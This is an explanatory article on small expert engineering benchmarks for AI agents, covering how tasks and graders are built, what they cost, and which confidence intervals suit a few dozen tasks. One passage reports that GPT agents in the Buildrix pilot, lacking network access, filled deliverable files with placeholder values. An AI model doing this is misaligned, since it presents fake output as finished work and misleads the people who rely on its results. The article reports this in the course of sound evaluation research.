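# Evaluating AI agents on expert engineering tasks with only a few dozen examples

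## What is an expert engineering benchmark for AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a problem in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a folder of files or a physics simulator. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method. Expert engineering benchmarks take their problems from professional practice, and engineers or researchers in the field write or vet them. The agent must produce what an engineer would deliver, such as a cable schedule, a circuit or a model of a building. Many of these benchmarks appeared in 2025 and 2026, and many contain between eight and about a hundred problems. People still use the average scores to rank AI systems and to judge whether agents are ready for engineering work. Whether a few dozen problems can support these judgments depends partly on statistics and partly on who chose the problems and how the scoring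 works.

### One task from the inside

A benchmark is a set of tasks. *PLE* (Physical-Engineering's Last Exam; Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) has 85, covering electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. Each task has four parts. The instruction is the brief an engineer would get on a live project. The environment is the project's file system, which contains drawings, spreadsheets, e-mails and sometimes outdated revisions. The deliverable specification names the files the agent must produce, and the grader scores those files.

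One PLE task concerns an equipment hall with 128 cabinets. The agent gets eight input files. One is a 3D model of the hall with the floor equipment in place and the space overhead empty. The others are supporting documents such as floor plans, equipment schedules, schematics and design codes. The agent takes positions from the plans, sizes from the schedules and heights from a section drawing, and has to reconcile the sheets where they conflict. It then has to route cable trays, power busways (enclosed metal bars that carry heavy currents), chilled-water pipes and fire sprinklers through the ceiling space.

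The deliverable is the finished 3D model. A program checks it for clashes, such as a pipe that passes through a column. It also checks that every row of cabinets and every cooling unit has its connections and that the clearances meet the codes. Finally, it measures the length of the routes, since shorter ones cost less. A single hard clash or unserved row brings the score to 0%.

Gates like that one decide many results. Han and colleagues tested 86 combinations of model and supporting software, giving each three attempts, or runs, at every task. That makes 1,032 runs across this task, a second coordination task and two site-design tasks. In 726 of them, the agent delivered files but scored zero because it failed an all-or-nothing gate.

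A textbook question about the same hall might instead be to find the thinnest cable that can carry a given current over a given length within a permitted voltage drop. It has one right answer, so the grader only has to compare the response with it. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark EngDesign, distinguishes conventional questions, which often have a "golden answer", from design problems, which have no golden design. For example, infinitely many controllers can hold a stirred tank at the right temperature while meeting the same performance limits, so EngDesign's grader simulates whatever controller the model proposes and checks how the tank behaves.

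Some tasks fall in between. The "Gold" set in *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 15 manually verified problems, each with one target number. To get the number, the model has to build a working simulation in COMSOL, a commercial package that splits an object into small elements and solves the physics approximately. The answer is as easy to check as a textbook answer, but reaching it takes much more work.

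A grader can also be a rubric instead of a simulator. A rubric is a weighted list of separate criteria that gives partial credit. In another PLE task, the agent checks part of a cost estimate against the drainage drawings and writes a memo for an engineer to sign. One criterion in the rubric is that the memo states a corrected subtotal of $1,303,717.70. Numbers the job depends on, like this one, have a weight of 10, and points of presentation have a weight of 1. Another language model, called an LLM judge, checks which criteria the memo meets.

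It also matters how much of the grader the agent sees while it works. In PLE it sees none of it, whereas *Frontier-Eng* (Navers Lab, 2026) lets the agent use the grader's feedback to improve its work. In one *Frontier-Eng* task, the agent starts with a simple charging plan for a lithium-ion cell and must find a faster one that stays within limits on voltage, temperature and ageing. After each proposal, a simulator reports whether the plan is allowed and how well it scores. The agent can keep trying until it runs out of attempts, and its best allowed plan counts. Doing well on this task shows that the agent can search with feedback from the grader. Getting the equipment hall right without that feedback is a different skill, so scores on the two benchmarks are not interchangeable, even if both are 60.

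The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its history and runs its actions. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a general-purpose harness as a publicly available loop through which a model can edit files, run commands and call other tools; Claude Code and Codex are two examples. The scaffold can affect the score. With Claude Opus 5.5, the PLE average ranged from 47.3% in the weakest of seven scaffolds to 50.6% in the strongest. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for planning space missions, counts the same model in two different scaffolds as two systems. Any agent score is therefore best read as a result for the model and scaffold together.

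### How many tasks there are

The smallest of these benchmarks contain very few tasks. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) began with eight pilot projects in building engineering, which practitioners had already completed and reported as taking between 8 and 160 working hours each. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) drew 20 tasks from 14 research papers. Its tasks involve improving language models rather than physical engineering, but the format is the same.

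Benchmarks from 2026 cover more of engineering but are not much larger than earlier ones. In chip design, *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (Analog Design Bench Team, 2026) contains 50 circuit problems collected from 17 designers. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 165 tasks in which the agent draws the physical layout of a circuit, but reports results on only 40 of them to limit evaluation time. In fluid dynamics, *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExtFoamBench, which consists of ten families of flow problems with ten versions of each.

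AstroAgentBench has 116 aerospace cases, 35 of which form the test set. *LLM-based Visual Code Completion for Aerospace Geometric Design* (2026) comes with a set of 18 design tasks. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks, which include designing an electric aircraft and working on concrete buildings, database engines and earthquake data. It gives the agent 4 to 18 hours for each task.

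Some sets are larger. FEABench has a second part, called Large, with 200 tasks. SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair, has 2,294 issues from 12 code repositories. *EngiWorld* (2026) has 1,301 expert-curated tasks across 26 professional engineering programs.

| Benchmark and source | Kind of work | Tasks | One task's share of an equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildrix, Jiang and colleagues | Building engineering | 8 | 12.5% |
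| FEABench Gold, Mudur and colleagues | Physics simulation | 15 | 6.7% |
| InnovatorBench, Wu and colleagues | Language-model research | 20 | 5.0% |
| OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues | Software, physical engineering, machine learning, science | 26 | 3.8% |
| AstroAgentBench, Wang and colleagues | Space mission planning | 35 | 2.9% |
| *Frontier-Eng* | Engineering optimisation | 47 | 2.1% |
| *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* | Analog circuits | 50 | 2.0% |
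| PLE, Han and colleagues | Buildings and infrastructure | 85 | 1.2% |
| ExtFoamBench, Yin and colleagues | Fluid dynamics | 100 | 1.0% |
| EngDesign, Guo and colleagues | Nine design fields | 101 | 1.0% |
| FEABench Large, Mudur and colleagues | Physics simulation | 200 | 0.5% |
| *EngiWorld* | Professional engineering software | 1,301 | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench, figure from Jiang and colleagues | Software repair | 2,294 | 0.04% |

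The last column shows why benchmark size matters. One lucky or unlucky result can shift the average by up to 12.5 points on Buildrix, but would have a negligible effect on SWE-bench.

Whole jobs, with messy inputs and a deliverable that somebody can check, remain scarce even in the larger benchmarks. Mudur and colleagues used a program to extract the 200 tasks of FEABench Large from software tutorials, most of which don't produce a number that can be checked. The set can measure how closely a model's code resembles the tutorial's, but the 15 Gold tasks are needed to test whether the model solved the problem. In chip design, *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) lists 353 problems, of which ten cover the complete route from a circuit description to a finished layout. FoamBench, an older fluid-dynamics set, has 126 tasks, and only 16 of them belong to its advanced part. EngiWorld is the exception on size,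 although its simplest tasks involve operating a single application. Specialists charge thousands of dollars to build one whole job, whereas SWE-bench could grow large because its issues already existed on GitHub and its grader runs software tests.

### What the tasks stand for

The tasks in a benchmark are meant to represent a larger body of work. The equipment hall task represents the coordination of building services in general, and PLE's 85 tasks together represent professional physical engineering. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.6% in its best scaffold. As an average on these 85 tasks, that score is close to a plain fact, since the three separate rounds averaged 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%. The score is also an estimate of how the agent would do on the much larger body of work the tasks came from, but this is far less certain because other engineers, or the same engineers in another month, would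 have written different tasks.

Statistics has tools for the part of this uncertainty that comes from chance. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value it estimates. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists.

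None of these corrects for a biased choice of tasks. Roughly 400 candidate tasks for OWE-Bench passed the automated checks, and 26 made it into the benchmark after a screening that removed tasks on which leading agents already did well. Even a score with a narrow confidence interval would therefore describe performance only on unusually hard tasks. Cole and colleagues accordingly limit their results to "this selected set of tasks" and make no claim about typical engineering work.

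### Three questions for one score

People use benchmark scores to answer at least three questions, each of which requires different evidence: how good a particular agent is, which of two agents is better, and whether an agent can do the job at all.

OWE-Bench illustrates all three. Fourteen models each attempted every task eight times, scored on a scale where 0% is the starting design and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6% (95% interval 46.2% to 63.0%). This is a rather vague answer to the first question, because the agent might be a little below the halfway mark or well above it.

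GPT-6 Astra came second with 44.2% and an interval from 36.5% to 51.9%. This overlaps the leader's interval, but the benchmark can still separate the two models because both faced the same 26 tasks. A hard task tends to lower both averages, so it matters less to the gap between them. When Cole and colleagues compared the two models task by task, they found a lead of between 3.7 and 17.1 points. The 26 tasks therefore show fairly clearly which of the two models leads, even though they give only a rough estimate of the leader's score. The order will not be as clear for every pair, since the models in second, third and fourth place are within 3.0 points of one another.

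Averages matter little for the third question. In the aircraft task, the agent designs a small electric aircraft without access to the simulator that will grade it. The simulator then flies the design through 34 hidden flights with varied wind and build conditions. Of the 112 attempts by all the models, one reached the ceiling, and it was one of the eight by Claude Fable 5.2. One success is enough to show that an agent can meet this target in this simulator, but it is weak evidence about whether the next attempt will succeed. If all 112 had failed, that would not have shown that the job was impossible for an agent with more time or a better scaffold.

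The best agent can even differ from one question to the next. On the 50 circuit problems of the *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, Claude Fable 5 passed 78.0% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 68.0%. Yet Sol solved 48 of the problems at least once in three runs, against 45 for Fable. Fable solved 32 problems in all three runs, while Sol solved only 18. Sol's lead of three problems out of 50 is weak evidence that it can solve a wider range of problems, but the gap in consistency is much harder to dismiss. Which count matters depends on the user. A design team that can easily test every circuit may be content with one success in three, while a team that has to use the first result will care about how many problems an agent solves every time.

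A claim that an agent can do a job also depends heavily on the grader, since one false pass is enough to produce the claim. Yin and colleagues ran their own agent, EasyFoam, on the 100 tasks of ExtFoamBench. It completed the required simulation workflow in 72 of them. Only 6 of these also passed the checks on numerical quality and on the physical results that the task asked for. A grader that checked only whether the simulation ran would also have passed the other 66.

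## Why do these benchmarks stop at a few dozen tasks?

These benchmarks are small mainly because almost every part of an expert task takes a specialist's time to build, including a grader that catches physically wrong simulations. Han and colleagues paid engineers an average of $4,663 for each PLE task the engineers wrote from start to finish. An agent's attempt at a task costs only about $54 on average, even in the most expensive configuration they tested. Expert labour isn't the only reason the sets are small, and agents have begun to take over some of the work.

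### How a task gets made

Making a task usually involves writing the brief, assembling the environment, producing a reference solution, building the grader, getting an expert to check the result, and testing how hard the task is.

A task description that would satisfy a colleague can still be too vague for a benchmark. Jiang and colleagues asked engineers to describe a finished project as if they were handing it to a coworker. A language model then checked the description against seven points, such as the input files, the deliverables and the scoring, and kept asking questions until all seven were clear. None of the eight original descriptions was complete. Clarifying one took a median of 16 rounds of questions and 65 minutes of the engineer's time, and the slowest took 133 minutes. On the seven tasks that allowed a comparison, agents succeeded in 5% of runs with the original description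 and in 76% with the clarified one. On one of these tasks, collecting weather data, all nine runs by Claude models with the original description fetched the right data but failed because the description had not specified columns with coordinates.

Building the environment can take much longer. Each PLE task comes with 61 files on average. For the 44 tasks that engineers wrote alone, they also made up 12 projects, down to the test reports and meeting minutes, and set several tasks in each. InnovatorBench's annotators instead started from published research code, removed the paper's key idea and the version history, and made sure the rest still ran.

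A benchmark team also has to find and fix software faults, then repeat the runs. In the Buildrix pilot, the sandbox for the GPT models had no network access, so these agents could not reach the weather service that the data task required. Some filled the files with placeholder values instead.

A reference solution shows that the task is possible and gives the grader something to compare with. Wu and colleagues asked their annotators to reproduce the original paper's result, which earns about 80 points on the task's scale. Buildrix gets its references with little extra work, because it accepts only projects that an engineer has already finished. Where many designs are acceptable, one reference may not be enough. Some PLE tasks ask for the cheapest design that meets the codes, and their graders need a proven lower limit on the cost of any such design.

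Writing a grader for an open-ended deliverable takes many small decisions. The 44 PLE tasks by engineers alone have 941 rubric items, or about 21 per task. In Buildrix, 30% of the 361 questions from the language model were about the scoring rubric, more than on any other subject. A task could enter the benchmark only after its finished scoring program gave the engineer's own deliverable a passing grade.

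Errors in all these parts often show up only when someone else looks at the task or an agent tries it. *COMPOSITE-STEM* (Waters, Nuzzi and Looram, 2026) describes how researchers checked 70 science tasks this way. They drafted a task, watched leading models attempt it, discussed the results with the organisers and corrected the wording or the rubric, over several rounds.

The difficulty check can send a task back to an earlier stage, usually because the task is too easy. Wu and colleagues instead made some tasks easier by adding helper scripts, because even the best model they tried could not produce and save training data correctly. Every such change requires more agent runs and expert hours. Selecting for difficulty also affects how far the scores apply to ordinary work.

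### What building costs

PLE reports its costs most clearly. Han and colleagues paid an average of $4,663 for each of the 44 tasks that engineers built alone. Agents built the other 41 from engineers' briefs, and for these they paid engineers an average of $3,157 to check each task and make it harder. The total is about $335,000, or $3,900 per task. A thousand tasks in the same proportions would cost about $3.9 million. These figures cover only the engineers' pay, not the researchers' time or the cost of the agents.

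InnovatorBench reports time instead of money. Its 13 annotators needed three days to two weeks for each task, so the 20 tasks took between 60 days and 40 weeks of one person's time. At that pace, 1,000 tasks would take one person between 8 and 38 years.

At 65 minutes per task, 1,000 Buildrix tasks would take only about 1,100 hours, but that excludes the 8 to 160 hours engineers had already spent on each project, which somebody else had paid for. A thousand such tasks would need a thousand finished projects, each with an owner willing to share it. At the time of the pilot, the platform had 18 registered users, 20 drafts and 12 accepted tasks. It lacked contributors with suitable projects, and shorter interviews would not have solved that.

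### What running costs

PLE's best configuration, Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code scaffold, costs $17.18 per task for one run. Three runs on all 85 tasks therefore cost about $4,400. Three runs on 1,000 tasks would cost about $51,500.

Other benchmarks have very different prices. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each on average. Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that this paid for only one run of each combination of model and scaffold. Three runs would have cost about $120,000. Prices also vary within a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench screened by people for faulty tasks, one task cost between $0.08 and $32.00 depending on the agent.

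The table applies these rates to a set the size of PLE and to one with 1,000 tasks.

| Expense and source | Rate | 85 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' pay, PLE tasks by engineers alone, Han and colleagues | $4,663 per task | $396,355 | $4,663,000 |
| Engineers' pay, PLE tasks built with agents, Han and colleagues | $3,157 per task | $268,345 | $3,157,000 |
| Three runs, Claude Sonnet 4 on InnovatorBench, Wu and colleagues | $32.92 per run | $8,395 | $98,760 |
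| Three runs, Claude Opus 5.5 on PLE, Han and colleagues | $17.18 per run | $4,381 | $51,540 |
| Three runs, GPT-6 Astra on PLE, Han and colleagues | $9.15 per run | $2,333 | $27,450 |
| Three runs, median agent on SWE-bench Verified, Ndzomga | $3.26 per run | $831 | $9,780 |
| Three runs, average agent on Buildrix, Jiang and colleagues | $0.58 per run | $148 | $1,740 |

The InnovatorBench figure covers only the calls to the model. Most InnovatorBench tasks also need eight 80 GB GPUs for up to 48 hours. Buildrix is cheap partly because its runs average nine minutes, compared with 63 minutes for the best PLE configuration.

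Building PLE cost about 76 times as much as running one agent on it, but a team pays to build the benchmark once and to run it for every agent it tests. Han and colleagues tested 86 configurations. Although most were cheaper than the best one, a comparison on that scale can still cost a good part of what was spent on building the tasks. Running costs are therefore a weak explanation for why nobody builds 1,000 tasks, but they would limit who could use them. A university group that can spend $4,400 on testing its agent may not have $51,500 to test it on 1,000 tasks.

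Benchmark teams already economise by running only some of the tasks. ICLayout-Bench reports results on only part of its set, and Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard uses 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A well-chosen subset can preserve much of the full benchmark's ranking.

### Licences, specialists and rejected tasks

Besides cost, benchmark builders face restrictions on software and documents. Engineers use commercial software, and running the simulations in FEABench requires a COMSOL licence. Real project files often belong to a client. PLE contains no confidential client material. Engineers created the files from scratch for the tasks they wrote alone. For the tasks built with agents, the files are public, openly licensed or made for the task, and the agent had to drop any source whose licence it could not confirm on the publisher's page.

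Suitable people are also scarce, and each tends to contribute only a few tasks. The *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* has about three problems per designer, InnovatorBench has 1.5 tasks per annotator, and COMPOSITE-STEM has 3.5 per contributor. At three tasks per person, a benchmark with 1,000 tasks would need more than 300 specialists. Some might agree to write more, but if a few people wrote most of the tasks, the benchmark would reflect their habits and their part of the field.

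Rejected candidates add to the cost of the tasks that remain. OWE-Bench kept 26 of roughly 400 candidates. If each candidate had cost only $500, each task in the final set would have cost about $7,700. A team that relies on expert authors can hardly afford to reject that many, so it has reason to repair weak tasks instead.

Tasks also lose their value as agents improve. Waters and colleagues cite GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts. GPT-4 scored 39% on it in 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. A team that spends $4 million on 1,000 tasks risks the same outcome, and a smaller set is cheaper to replace.

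### Fifteen checked problems or 200 unchecked ones

FEABench's two sets show the tradeoff between having more tasks and checking each one by hand. Mudur and colleagues took both sets from the public tutorials for COMSOL. The small set, Gold, has 15 problems, drawn only from tutorials that had fewer than 20 pages, needed no imported shapes and took no more than a minute to solve. An expert user wrote the first two or three problem descriptions, and a language model drafted the rest. People then ran each reference solution, confirmed that it produced the target number and corrected anything missing or wrong in the description. The 200 tasks in the Large set did not go through this manual check.

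The larger set gives more precise averages. One measure is the fraction of the reference solution's physics modules that the model also selects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.71 on Gold, with a standard error of 0.13, and 0.50 on Large, with a standard error of 0.03.

But a model can select the right modules and still get the wrong answer, and this only shows up on Gold. The best agent on Gold, which used the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced a relevant number for two of the 15 problems. Only one was within 10% of the target, and probably by coincidence, since the agent reported COMSOL's default temperature of 20°C and the correct answer was 18.3°C. Mudur and colleagues could therefore tell that the agent had probably solved none of the problems.

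The language model's drafts sped up the work on Gold. The remaining bottlenecks were checking by hand and finding tutorials that were simple enough and led to a numerical answer.

### Agents that build benchmarks

In PLE's Creator–Solver pipeline, agents do more of the work. An engineer first fills in a form that describes the situation, the inputs, the goal, the constraints, the way to verify a solution and the expected output. An agent called the Creator then looks for real engineering documents, writes the full brief and builds the grader and the reference deliverables. Another agent, the Solver, typically makes three attempts without seeing the grader or the references. If its average score is too high, the Creator reads the logs to find what made the task easy. It may then add constraints, change the objective or search for more documents. An independent audit checks the reference answers.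 Finally, an engineer reviews the whole task and, where possible, makes it even harder.

This pipeline produced more varied tasks. Each of its 41 tasks has its own project, while the 44 tasks by engineers alone share 12. It reduced engineers' pay per task by only about a third, from $4,663 to $3,157, and running the agents costs extra. The finished tasks also take longer to run. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code spends 97 minutes on an average attempt, compared with 31 minutes for a task by engineers alone. This may be partly because the pipeline's tasks more often ask for a complete design package.

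*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much more of the process for software development tasks at Meta. The system takes its tasks from code changes that developers have already merged, so most of each task already exists. The title and summary of the change become the brief, the code just before the change is the environment, and the developer's version is the reference. A language model scores the agent's version by comparing it with the reference.

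The system then tests the whole set by running four models of roughly known strength on it. A clearly stronger model should pass at least 5 percentage points more tasks than a weaker one, and every pass rate should be between 10% and 85%. If the results don't meet both conditions, the system changes its search, for example to find larger code changes, and tries again. One round takes about 480 agent runs on 120 tasks and can finish within a few hours. Shahidi and colleagues built five benchmarks this way, with roughly 600 tasks in their pools.

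Three experts then reviewed a random sample of 30 tasks, one expert per task, and rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. If the sample is typical, about 120 of the 600 tasks are poor, although with so few reviewed the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 220. Four of the six poor tasks had unclear or incomplete descriptions. The experts also examined 58 of the grader's verdicts and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed an agent for leaving out details that were not in the task description. The automatic test can miss tasks with incomplete descriptions because the missing details may lower every model's score by a similar amount.

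People still supervise the system partly because it makes mistakes. In one early benchmark, a model scored 0% because its name in the configuration was invalid. The system attributed the score to low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The researchers later had to retract their approval of the benchmark, and a person now reviews every acceptance and rejection.

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can build a cheap substitute for an existing benchmark. Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a grader that would rank models in the same order as either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agent could see how seven models had done on the original benchmark, but three others were hidden until the end. Across ten attempts, the new benchmarks put between 41% and 69% of model pairs in the right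 order. Guessing would get about 50%, and five of the ten did worse.

Some agents had fitted their tasks too closely to the models they could see. A benchmark built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered 70% of the pairs of visible models correctly, but only 14% of the pairs that included a hidden model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the generated benchmarks are "far from being reliable substitutes" for the expensive ones. The strongest builders in the test were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better. But these agents had the correct order from an existing expensive benchmark, which a team in a new field of engineering would lack.

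### Do the sets have to be this small?

Expert benchmarks can be much larger than a few dozen tasks. EngiWorld has more than 1,000, though some of them are simple. Benchmark Factory produced hundreds of tasks from one company's records, and about four in five of the tasks sampled were at least acceptable. A benchmark of 1,000 whole engineering jobs would cost $4 million, which most university groups can't afford but a company that trains leading models can. Recruiting several hundred suitable engineers could be harder than getting the money.

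SWE-bench and Benchmark Factory could both draw on finished work. Other engineering firms have finished projects too, and Buildrix shows that an engineer can turn one into a usable task in about an hour. These firms could build larger private benchmarks at a much lower cost than PLE's. Public benchmarks would still depend on permission to release the files and on graders that can check drawings and simulations as reliably as software tests check code.

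Automation has made it cheaper to search for documents, draft briefs, write grading programs and try out tasks. Experts still have to judge whether the job is realistic, whether the reference is right and whether the brief contains everything the grader checks for. PLE paid $3,157 per task for the engineers' final review and changes alone. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would cost more than $3 million, even if agents did everything else for free.

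## How precise is a score based on a few dozen tasks?

An agent that passes 10 of 20 independent tasks could plausibly have a true pass rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. At the same observed pass rate, the margin is about ±13 points with 50 tasks, ±10 with 85 and ±4 with 500. These margins assume one run per task and cover only random variation. Most benchmark papers that report a margin use a textbook formula that works badly on small sets, especially when an agent passes almost everything or almost nothing, although better formulas are just as easy to use.

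### The standard error of a pass rate

An agent's true pass rate is the share of tasks it would pass across all the work the benchmark represents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the benchmark's tasks as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy" and performance on the benchmark's fixed set of tasks "benchmark accuracy".

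Suppose the true pass rate is p, and a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. A pass has probability p and lies 1 − p above the average. A fail has probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If the tasks are independent, their variances add up, so the total number of passes in n tasks has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n gives the pass rate, and this divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

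standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so evaluators usually substitute the observed pass rate. For 10 passes in 20 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/20) = 0.112, or 11.2 percentage points. This includes random variation both in which tasks ended up in the benchmark and in the agent's single run at each.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. About 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The usual 95% interval, often called the normal or Wald interval, is therefore the observed pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example, that gives 50% ± 21.9 points.

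### Where the normal interval fails

If the agent fails all 20 tasks, the observed pass rate and its standard error are both 0. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, even though the agent might still pass other tasks. If it passes one task, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a pass rate can't be negative. The interval also goes below 0% after two or three passes, and above 100% after 17, 18 or 19.

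*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results. One example is a 20-question test in which agents spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Another is a set of 15 competition math problems.

An interval that looks reasonable may still come from a method that misses the true pass rate too often. A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value, which should be 95% of the time for a 95% interval. Suppose an agent with a true pass rate of exactly 50% attempts ten tasks. The normal interval contains 50% if the agent passes three to seven of them, which happens 89.1% of the time. With 12 tasks, the interval contains 50% only if the agent passes four to eight, and coverage falls to 85.4%.

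Adding tasks can make coverage worse. The number of passes is always a whole number, so coverage can jump when one more or one fewer possible count gives an interval that contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that at a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 tasks, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. Many textbooks allow the normal interval if the expected numbers of passes and fails are both at least 5 or 10. With 40 tasks at a true rate of 50%, both are 20, but coverage is still too low.

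Bowyer and colleagues tested how often several types of interval contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse.

Coverage drops much further when true rates are close to 0% or 100%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. On average, the normal interval covered the true rate 69.1% of the time with 15 tasks, 87.5% with 50 and 91.3% with 100. Most of the low coverage comes from zero-width intervals, which occur when an agent passes or fails every task. An agent with a true rate of 2% fails all 15 tasks 74% of the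 time, and the interval then always misses the true rate. Difficult engineering benchmarks are likely to produce scores of 0%, at least when they are new.

Miller recommends the normal interval, but his examples have between 164 and 9,622 questions. For large sets, the choice of formula hardly matters. Bowyer and colleagues don't say how large a set must be for the normal interval to be safe. They argue that nobody needs to know, because the better intervals do no worse on large sets.

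### Better intervals for small sets

Edwin Wilson published an alternative in 1927. The normal method calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate, which is why the interval vanishes at 0%. Wilson's method instead goes through every possible true rate r and calculates the standard error that r would produce. It keeps r if the observed pass rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For k passes in n tasks, with z = 1.96, the interval is:

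(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

Since z² is close to 4, the centre is roughly (k + 2)/(n + 4). Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes this as adding about four proxy observations, half of them successes and half failures. The extra observations pull extreme scores towards 50%, and their influence fades as the number of real tasks grows. In the earlier example with 12 tasks and a true rate of 50%, Wilson's interval contains the true rate 96.1% of the time.

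The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. It excludes a true rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as low as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a result at least as high less than 2.5% of the time. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is, but it makes the interval wider than most cases need, so Brown and colleagues called it "wastefully conservative". In Arawjo's simulations, its average coverage was 97.6%.

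A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about how likely each possible true rate was before the test. The simplest assumption is that all rates from 0% to 100% were equally likely. After k passes in n tasks, the probability of a true rate r is proportional to r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k). This is the Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th percentile to its 97.5th. If the starting assumption is right, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying in this particular interval. For a confidence interval, 95% is instead the share of repeated tests in which the computed interval would contain the true rate.

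The table compares the four methods on a 20-task benchmark.

| Passes out of 20 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta, all rates equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 0% to 25% | 1% to 24% |
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 27% to 73% | 30% to 70% |
| 18 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% | 70% to 97% |
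| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The Wilson and Beta intervals agree to the nearest percentage point, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of preference. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. Arawjo recommends Wilson for pass/fail scores because its coverage stays between 94.6% and 96.0% at every size from 15 to 100 tasks. Some engineering benchmarks use the Wilson interval, including *PCBSchemaGen* (2026), which tests printed circuit board design.

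Wilson's interval can miss the true rate too often when that rate is very low or very high. An agent with a true rate just under 0.9% will pass at least one of 20 tasks about 16% of the time. Whenever it does, the whole interval lies above the true rate, so coverage is only about 84%. Clopper–Pearson is safer if a wrong claim about a rare success would have serious consequences.

The next table shows how the margin at a 50% pass rate depends on the number of tasks. The benchmarks are included only as examples of each size, since several of them give partial credit.

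| Tasks | A benchmark of this size | Standard error | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Buildrix | 17.7 points | ±34.6 points | ±28.5 points |
| 20 | InnovatorBench | 11.2 points | ±21.9 points | ±20.1 points |
| 50 | *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* | 7.1 points | ±13.9 points | ±13.4 points |
| 85 | PLE | 5.4 points | ±10.6 points | ±10.4 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points | ±4.4 points |

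Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many. A pass/fail benchmark would need about 380 tasks for a margin of ±5 points. At PLE's average cost of $3,900 per task, expanding from 85 tasks to 380 would cost about $1.15 million.

The margin of error is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards either end, but only slightly over the range where most useful scores fall. Claude Fable 5 passed 78% of its runs on the 50 analog circuit problems. If that figure came from one run per problem, the Wilson interval would be 65% to 87%, so a design team could expect anywhere from about one failure in three to one in eight.

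### No successes in 20 tasks

A score of zero is common on hard benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that an agent lacks the ability. When an agent solves none of n tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²). For 20 tasks at 95% confidence (z = 1.96), the upper limit is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%.

The limit reflects how often agents of different ability would fail every task. An agent with a true pass rate of 10% would fail all 20 tasks 12% of the time. At a true rate of 16%, the chance is about 3%, and at 25% it is 0.3%. Twenty failures therefore rule out an agent that usually succeeds, but not one that succeeds on about one task in eight. Such an agent could still be useful to a company that can run it many times and check the results cheaply.

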